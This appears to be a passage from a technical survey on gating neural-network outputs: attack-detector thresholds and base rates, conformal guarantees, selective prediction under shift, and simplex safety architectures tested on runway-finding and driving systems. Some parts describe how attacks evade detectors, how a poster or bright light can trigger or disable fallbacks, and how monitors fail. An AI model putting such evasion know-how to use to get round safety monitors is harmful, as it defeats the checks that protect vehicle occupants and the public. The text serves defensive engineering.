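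An attacker can make both numbers in the rule inaccurate. Attacks on uncertainty can raise the network's confidence in a wrong answer, which makes p too high. The value of g normally comes from past data, which may no longer apply if attackers change their behaviour in response to the rule.

For example, let g now be the probability that an input is an attack. Suppose 10,000 past inputs had a certain suspicion score, and 100 of them were attacks. Then g is 0.01 for that score, and with p = 0.99 accepting an input costs 1.99, so the system accepts it. Attackers who discover this send 1,000 more inputs designed to get the same score. Now 1,100 of 11,000 are attacks, g is 0.10, and accepting costs 10.9. If the engineers update g, the system rejects the whole group, including 9,900 legitimate inputs, and the attackers can move to a different score.

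The version without π has the same weakness, because it still depends on what the problem inputs look like. Chow's rule therefore works for fog and worn runway markings, whose frequency engineers can measure, but it gives no stable threshold against an attacker watching the system's decisions.

### When most alarms are false

Even if attackers don't adapt, the rarity of attacks limits what an alarm can mean. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks. The share of alarms that are real is

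0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × false alarm rate)

The table applies this to a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The last column gives the smallest loss from an attack at which rejecting a flagged input is worthwhile, if each rejection causes a loss of 5.

| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Attack cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
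| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 | 531 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 58 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | about half | 10 |

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, accepting an attack incurs a loss of 100, and rejecting an input incurs a loss of 5. At a false alarm rate of 1%, accepting a flagged input has an expected loss of less than 1, so the alarm shouldn't change the decision to accept it. A better detection rate hardly helps, because even if the detector caught every attack, only 1 alarm in 101 would be real.

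People tend to overlook this effect, which is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. (A footnote mentions that people who want to get past ordinary burglar alarms do it in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.)

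A silent detector is also less informative than it seems. With no detector at all, 99.99% of these inputs are harmless anyway.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. Waiting can help because several alarms about one user are much stronger evidence than a single alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1%, two independent alarms would raise the chance that the user is an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to 47%. Real alarms about the same user are rarely independent, though, since a legitimate security researcher may trigger one every day.

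Base rates are less of a problem for ordinary novelty. If 5% of a winter's runway images show fog and the same detector has a 1% false alarm rate, 83% of its alarms would be correct.

### Conformal thresholds

Since the false alarm rate matters so much, engineers may want to guarantee it. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that do this by ranking a new input among held-out examples. The engineers set aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute their suspicion scores. A new input with score s gets a p-value, which *Conformal link prediction for false discovery rate control* (2023) gives as

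p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 19 calibration images, and their three highest scores are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. A new image with a score of 0.95 is more suspicious than all of them, so its p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. A second new image with a score of 0.50 is less suspicious than two of them, so its p-value is 3/20 = 0.15. If the system rejects images with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it rejects the first and accepts the second.

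The false alarm rate of this rule is at most 5%. If the new image comes from the same source as the 19 calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest. This holds for any score and any distribution of images. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them.

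The argument requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Scores of independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable. The condition fails if the calibration images were taken in summer and the flights happen in winter. It also fails for consecutive video frames, because they resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration images.

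Even with exchangeable scores, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky calibration set may cause too many false alarms for as long as it is used. With 19 images, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that hold for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a threshold with the same kind of guarantee. In the simplest case, the system rejects only images that score higher than every calibration image. With 45 calibration images, this keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% with at least 90% probability, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10.

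Engineers can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what Axelsson's security officer would care about. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests, limits this share on average when applied to conformal p-values. But it doesn't remove the base-rate problem. To flag a single attack among 10,000 inputs while keeping the expected share of false alarms below 50%, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which requires at least 19,999 calibration images.

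Combining p-values from a batch also requires care, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a common way to test whether a batch contains any outliers, can have a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set.

None of these guarantees limits missed attacks, because the calculation uses only familiar inputs. A detector that gave every image a random score could meet a 5% limit on false alarms while catching only 5% of attacks. *iDECODe* (2022), which scores an input by how a network responds to transformed copies of it, also has a proven limit on false detections but none on misses. A conformal threshold on the energy score would keep false alarms at 5% but miss nearly all of the PGD attacks that Lorenz and colleagues tested, because those images score as unusually familiar. Limiting misses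 in the same way would require a calibration set of attacks exchangeable with future ones, and attackers have no reason to keep their attacks similar to past ones.

### Risk–coverage curves

A system's operators may care more about how often its accepted answers are wrong. The *coverage* of a threshold is the share of inputs whose answers the system accepts, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. A *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

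Suppose a network makes ten predictions, and the sixth and ninth most confident are wrong. At 50% coverage the risk is 0, at 60% it is 1/6 (17%), at 80% it is 1/8 (12.5%), and at full coverage it is 20%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over the ten possible coverage levels, which is 0.086 here. A perfect ranking would put both errors last, so it would have no errors up to 80% coverage and an AURC of 0.031.

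Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied the gap between real and perfect rankings of predictions in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made confidence match accuracy more closely but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles reduced the gap the most, because averaging the outputs of several networks can change which predictions rank highest.

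Designers can also choose a threshold to meet a target error rate on accepted inputs. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93% accuracy. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted calibration images and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target, it picks the one that accepts the most images. With a target of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, a threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong.

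The result was far below the target because the limits had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once. Even a threshold with no errors would need 171 accepted calibration images to qualify, compared with 59 if it were the only one tested. Adding a feature distance to the softmax scores lowered coverage to 80.6%.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, had more success with distances. Their score compares an image's distance to training images that the network classified correctly with its distance to those it got wrong. They added this score to the gap between the two largest logits. For a CLIP model on ImageNet, the AURC was 0.091 with the top softmax probability, 0.048 with the logit gap alone and 0.040 with the combination. Most of the improvement came from replacing the softmax probability with the logit gap. When they mixed corrupted images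 into the test set, the AURC rose to 0.151 for the softmax probability and 0.113 for the combination.

### Selective prediction when conditions change

Gogulapati's guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to a perfect ranking grew as corruption became more severe, and also when a cancer detector was tested on images from a different hospital.

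*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a target is missed under such shifts, using language models that choose from a list of options, such as topics for a news item. The researchers chose thresholds for a target risk of 10% using familiar data and two kinds of shifted data. They then tested the thresholds on nine other shifted sets with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model.

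The table compares three rules for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The first two set a threshold from an upper limit on the error rate, much as Gogulapati did. The learned score also uses the number of options and the margin between the top two.

| Rule | Model size | Coverage | Selective risk | Tests above 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.6B | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 0.6B | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
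| Conformal sets | 0.6B | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Top probability | 4B | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 4B | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Conformal sets | 4B | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

*Conformal sets* list all the options that remain plausible for an input, and the system answers only if the set has one option. The sets are designed to contain the right option for 90% of all inputs, but this doesn't guarantee that 90% of the system's answers are right. If half the inputs get a single option, and the 10% of inputs whose sets miss the right option all fall in that half, 20% of the answers are wrong.

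The learned score was clearly better, but its error rate still exceeded the target in some tests, and on some datasets no threshold would have helped. On customer requests to a bank and on financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30–60% of the time. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, thresholding the learned score rejected only 36% of the inputs for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one.

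Novelty did not help as much as the theory of Franc and colleagues might suggest. Saeed and colleagues included the distance from familiar inputs in the learned score, instead of using it only to choose between thresholds. Over three target levels, the number of tests above the target rose from 16 to 20 out of 81 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. In the two example shifts used to train the score, the model tended to be wrong on distant inputs, but this wasn't true of some of the other shifts. The theoretical rule needs the distribution of the novel inputs that will actually arrive, which two example shifts approximate poorly.

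How much rejection helps also depends on the size of the shift. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained a small language model to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings. On new filings, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% with the highest confidence. On financial news, rejection reduced the error rate from 58.8% to about 15–25%, but only at low coverage. On general tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score could be used to pick out a usefully large group of reliable answers.

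The model's best score for detecting errors also changed. On filings it was the probability of the whole output, with an AUROC of 0.84, but on tweets that fell to 0.63. The AUROC for the probability of just the words in each name fell less, from 0.80 to 0.72. Zheng and colleagues suggest that most of the output is formatting, which the model produces with near certainty whatever the text. A designer who compared these two scores only on filings would have chosen the one that did worse on tweets.

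Saeed and colleagues recommend checking for a severe shift in the data before relying on the model's confidence in individual answers. To detect prior shift, in which only the frequency of each class changes, they compared how often the model predicted each label over 50 inputs with the usual frequencies. This caught 95–99% of the changes, which their detectors based on confidence and internal features missed.

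A guarantee under shift is possible if engineers can justify stronger assumptions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same, and that no kind of input becomes more than B times as common as it was in the calibration data. If rainy images become twice as common, B = 2 could be enough. If the calibration data contained no fog, no finite B would cover an image of a foggy runway.

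## Using detectors to gate decisions in a safety architecture

A *gate* is the part of a system that lets a network's answer through only under certain conditions. Rejecting an answer makes the system safer only if the system has a better alternative and enough time to carry it out. For example, after flagging a video frame, an aircraft landing system might ignore that frame, hand control to the pilot or abandon the approach.

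### The parts of a gate

A gate consists of a monitor (a detector or some other check), decision logic that turns the monitor's output into an action, and a fallback. The gate can work only if there is enough time for all three to act. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres, so a reliable alarm has to come at least 50 metres before an obstacle. If a faulty network is accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared during that half second, the distance rises to about 57 metres.

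*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) generalises this with the idea of a *recoverable* state, one from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The gate has to switch to the fallback before the system leaves the set of recoverable states. Engineers commonly shrink this set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

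*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has to resolve the problem. Most of the detectors in earlier sections provide only a signal and perhaps a threshold, so the engineer has to specify the rest.

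The response can also be partial. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *switching*, which transfers control to the fallback, from *shielding*, which blocks or modifies individual actions and otherwise leaves the network in control.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

The *simplex architecture* pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. A monitor lets the untrusted controller operate the machine while conditions are safe, and switches to the trusted one when they are not. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The trusted controller can be much less capable, as long as engineers can verify that it keeps the machine safe.

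Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. One balances a rod upright on a rotating arm. If x lists the angles and angular velocities of the arm and rod, the researchers calculated a matrix P such that the trusted controller should be able to recover from any state with

xᵀPx < 1

A neural network controls the motor while this number stays below 1. If someone pushes the rod and the number exceeds 1, the trusted controller takes over until it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between the controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a time limit for the same purpose and returns control only after the trusted controller has had long enough to stabilise the machine.

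A strict guarantee would require the monitor to check the predicted next state, because one bad command could push the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues skipped this prediction because timing was tight, and no such failure occurred in their experiments. Their recoverable region was also only an estimate, although simulations with varied parameters found no unsafe states on its boundary. In general, a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable region, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out.

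The control loop leaves little time for a detector to run. It repeats every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, including one run of a tiny network. Calculating xᵀPx took less than a microsecond, but Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs of the network would probably take too long.

The other system is a small rover that drives down a corridor. As the rover nears an obstacle, the trusted controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it until a person acknowledges the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the 100 milliseconds between sensor readings. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The speed limits took effect in the curves, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

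The rover's monitor measured the distance to obstacles with LiDAR, a laser sensor, so it didn't need to recognise the attack. It would have responded the same way if the network had misread a strange image. This is a big advantage over the detectors in earlier sections, but it requires a way to check safety without the network. A runway finder has no such check if the camera is the only sensor that can locate the runway.

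*Perception Simplex* (2022) applies the idea to obstacle detection, which is one part of perception. A separate obstacle detector, simple enough to verify, runs alongside a car's neural networks. If the networks miss an obstacle that could cause a collision, the safety layer abandons the journey to avoid the obstacle. This covers obstacles that the networks miss, but not a stop sign that they misclassify.

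Uncertainty and novelty scores can also trigger the switch to the backup controller in a simplex system. Nesti and colleagues list them as options but did not test any. Zheng and colleagues suggest tightening the limits as uncertainty rises and switching if it gets too high, but they warn against treating an uncertainty estimate as a safety guarantee. A threshold that engineers chose by testing is still unproven when it is part of a verified architecture.

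### Two monitors and a fallback without a neural network

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for the software that identifies objects around a car. Several different networks run at once, and a *function monitor* compares their lists of objects. The monitor considers only a zone around the car, set by the car's speed, steering and braking distance, because disagreements about distant objects would raise too many alarms. If one network differs too much from the others, a voter excludes it and the system combines the outputs of the rest.

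The networks might all fail on the same unfamiliar scene, so an *anomaly monitor* also compares the camera images with the training data. Its alarm is meant to switch the car to a fallback without neural networks. The fallback clusters LiDAR points and classifies each cluster by fixed rules, such as treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop. Both monitors save the sensor data for retraining, and a remote operator can take over if the car cannot resolve the problem.

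The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box in the road with a poster of a car on it. The camera network labelled it a truck, the LiDAR network did not recognise a vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks there was no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not identify which network was wrong.

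In the other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. After retraining with the recorded scene, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. The ordinary driving software would then have been responsible for avoiding the person.

Aslam and colleagues ran these tests as demonstrations and reported no error rates. Both alarms led to an emergency stop, and the team had not yet tested the switch to the LiDAR fallback. That test matters because a person lying down may fit the fallback's rule for pedestrians no better than they fitted the network's training data.

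### Counting the gains and costs of a gate

Dario and colleagues did measure error rates in their runway experiment. They used three measures, each of them a share of all n images:

- *Safety gain* = (wrong answers rejected) / n
- *Residual hazard* = (wrong answers accepted) / n
- *Availability cost* = (right answers rejected) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. The detection rate is the safety gain divided by that error rate. For example, if a network gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor rejects 50 of those 200 and 100 of the other 800, the safety gain is 0.05, the residual hazard is 0.15 and the availability cost is 0.10. The detection rate is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

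The network was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a box around the runway. Its training set had 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and its test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An answer counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area they covered, and the network drew no extra boxes. Because this standard is strict, some of the answers counted as wrong may have been fairly close.

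Three monitors worked in series. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checked four simple image statistics, such as brightness. Images that passed both went through the network and then a model-scope monitor, a box monitor fitted only to training runways that had been correctly detected. The table gives the results per 1,000 images and the error rate among accepted images, calculated from those results.

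| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers refused | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and model scope | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
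| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught 97 of the 202 errors, or 48%. The combined gain was not far below the sum of the individual gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 311 of the 798 correct answers. Of the 592 images the system accepted, 105 were wrong, so the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

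Refusing 408 images at random would catch 82 errors on average, only 15 fewer than the three monitors caught. The OOD monitor contributed least. Adding it to the other two made the system refuse another 131 images, of which 23 (about 18%) were errors. This matches the error rate among all the images the other two had accepted. The OOD monitor caught different errors from the other monitors, but probably just because it refused different images.

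These figures are a somewhat unfair measure of the ODD monitor, because its job is to enforce the specification whether or not the network would have been right. About a fifth of the test images violated the specification, and an aircraft on a normal approach should produce far fewer violations. Within the ODD, the other two monitors refused 203 of 795 images, and the network was wrong on 51 of those (25%). Its error rate on all images in the ODD was 19.6%, so the two monitors did only slightly better than refusing images at random.

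Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems. Refusing one image doesn't have to end a landing, since the next frame may be acceptable, but refusals and errors are likely to cluster when conditions stay the same.

### The same monitors on corrupted images

In a second experiment, the researchers applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. They left the position and angle data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The table shows six of the fifteen results, again per 1,000 images.

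| Corruption | Wrong answers | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct answers refused by OOD monitor | Errors caught by model-scope monitor | Correct answers refused by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 281 | 238 | 572 | 66 | 85 |
| Fog, mild | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 |
| Fog, strong | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
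| Defocus blur, strong | 616 | 616 | 384 | 130 | 154 |
| Noise, strong | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

Averaged over all fifteen tests, the OOD monitor caught 82% of errors, while the model-scope monitor caught 19%. The OOD monitor caught more mostly because it refused most images. It refused 71% of the correct answers over all fifteen tests, and it refused every image with strong noise or strong defocus blur.

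Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. That seems right for noise and defocus blur, where the network was wrong so often that there were few correct answers to reject. It is less clear for strong fog, where the OOD monitor rejected 666 correct answers to catch 281 errors. The monitor also failed to detect some harmful changes, such as medium frosted blur, where it missed 327 of 386 errors.

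The model-scope monitor was hardly better than random rejection, because it rejected 19% of errors and 17% of correct answers. With strong noise it was worse than random, rejecting 6% of errors and 46% of correct answers. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the features of each runway the network detects, so if the network fails to detect the runway at all, there may be no features to check.

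Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor to filter out clearly abnormal images, then applying the model-scope monitor to the rest. Their results support this order, but the OOD monitor uses only four simple image statistics, so it has a lot of room for improvement.

### Matching the response to the cause

Novel inputs, attacks and harmful requests require different responses, both at once and afterwards.

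| Cause | Immediate response | What to do with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Novel input | switch to the fallback | label it and collect similar data for training |
| Suspected attack | use a fallback that doesn't rely on the affected input | keep it as evidence, alert security staff and don't learn from it |
| Harmful request | refuse or send to human review | check it against the policy and look for repeated misuse |

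The pedestrian test shows why collecting novel inputs is worthwhile. One recorded scene was enough to prevent the same alarm next time. But if the car used the same process for attacks, an attacker could show it an odd pattern repeatedly until retraining taught the anomaly monitor that the pattern was normal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists poisoned training data and physically triggered backdoors among the threats to robots, and recommends recording where training data came from. A person should therefore establish the cause of an alarm before its data goes into the training set. (Developers may still want to train on a known attack, correctly labelled, but that should be a deliberate decision.)

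Treating every alarm as an attack would mishandle inputs that are unusual but not malicious. A landing system that encountered fog could be locked until security staff had investigated, and engineers would discard the foggy images they most needed for training. Chatbot users with unusual dialects or rare medical questions might lose their accounts.

A fallback for novel inputs may also be the wrong response to a harmful request. If a robot switches from its language model to a simpler planner as a precaution, the planner may carry out the dangerous instruction because it can't apply the policy. According to the survey, a verbal refusal is also ineffective if the model can still issue motor commands or run code, so one policy has to cover every channel through which the system can act.

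Conversely, refusal makes no sense for a moving car. The car cannot decline to deal with an unfamiliar object in front of it.

A detector often cannot identify why an input is unusual, for example whether a road sign is worn or has a sticker meant to cause an error. The system can still choose an immediate response, such as slowing down, based on the physical situation and leave the decision about training until later. Developers can separate the causes further with language models by running a policy classifier alongside the checks for manipulation and combining several layers of safeguards.

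### How gates fail

A monitor can fail on the same inputs as the network it checks. Suppose a network is wrong on one input in 1,000 and its monitor misses 1% of problem inputs on average. If these failures were independent, one wrong answer would get through per 100,000 inputs. But if the monitor misses half of the inputs that the network gets wrong, one gets through per 2,000. The noise results suggest that a monitor that uses the network's own features is especially vulnerable to such shared failures. Separate sensors help, but according to the survey they may still share a clock, a power supply, a calibration procedure or training data.

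Shared software causes the same problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simplex guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the decision logic run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the trusted and untrusted parts in separate, isolated virtual machines and gave only the untrusted one internet access. Both still ran on the same chip, so a hardware failure could disable both.

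A correct alarm can still come too late. For example, requiring five suspicious video frames in a row can reduce false alarms, but at ten frames per second it adds a delay of 0.4 seconds, during which the car from the earlier example travels another 8 metres. The survey therefore recommends measuring the whole delay from sensor to actuator, including the slowest cases, because some responses can miss their deadline even when the average delay is acceptable.

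The fallback may itself be dangerous. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm fixed to a bench, but for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot, the survey recommends other responses, such as finding a stable support or putting the load down. A car that brakes hard on a motorway risks being hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

Engineers therefore have to design the fallback for the situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling them level and pulling up. It also describes designs that keep calculating a safe path while the untrusted controller operates, and switch to the most recent safe path if something goes wrong. These designs can work where no single manoeuvre is safe everywhere, but they need an accurate model of the surroundings.

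An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. The box with the poster made the test car stop, and anyone could repeat that on a public road without knowing how the networks work. Mild brightening made the OOD monitor in the runway experiment refuse 81% of images, so a bright light aimed at the camera might disable a similar system. Gradual responses make such attacks less rewarding, because slowing a car down achieves less than stopping it. Waiting for confirmation from a second sensor also helps, but it leaves less time to respond to a real obstacle.

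Operators may also stop paying attention to alarms, as Axelsson expected of security officers. In 311 of the 408 refusals (76%) on the ordinary runway images, the refused answer was correct, so most alerts to a pilot would be unnecessary. The survey lists alert overload as a way monitoring can fail but does not measure it, so the false alarm rate that pilots or drivers would tolerate remains unclear.

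People react too slowly to prevent most collisions or falls, so the survey recommends automatic protection against these and human judgement for decisions that allow more time. It also recommends that when the system hands control to an operator, it report what it was doing, what hazard it detected and how long the operator has to respond. Without a clear record of who is in control, the operator and the system may each rely on the other to act.

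An alarm may be easier to act on if it comes with a reason. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that learns readable rules about when a car's object detector is reliable, based on the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image quality. An alarm can then refer to conditions a driver understands, such as darkness or low contrast. They report that, on their driving data, the monitor increased safety more than existing monitors did while maintaining availability. Such rules would presumably miss a subtle attack on a clear day.

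### Rules and standards in late 2026

The rules most relevant to these systems support runtime monitoring but leave the choice of detector to the designer. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation, which is guidance and not law, recommends monitoring whether a learned component's inputs stay within the range and distribution that engineers specified for it. Dario and colleagues cite the paper in support of OOD monitoring. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI.

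In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. It extends two safety standards to machine learning: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. It includes safety measures during operation as well as development. A PAS (publicly available specification) needs less consensus than a full standard, and compliance is voluntary. According to Aslam and colleagues, ISO 26262 already requires the most highly automated cars to keep operating safely after a component fails, so an emergency stop may not always be an adequate fallback.

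Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. It lists redundancy, such as backup plans, as a way to achieve robustness. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A system that keeps learning after release must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later training, which is another reason to be careful about retraining on whatever a monitor records.

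Providers of high-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for standalone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part and taking full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

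The Act leaves aircraft and cars mainly to the rules of their own sectors, which future legislation must align with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A hospital's diagnostic software is therefore likely to come under Article 15 directly, while the requirements for a landing system will depend on what EASA adopts. None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum loss of availability, so designers have to derive both from the safety targets for the whole system.
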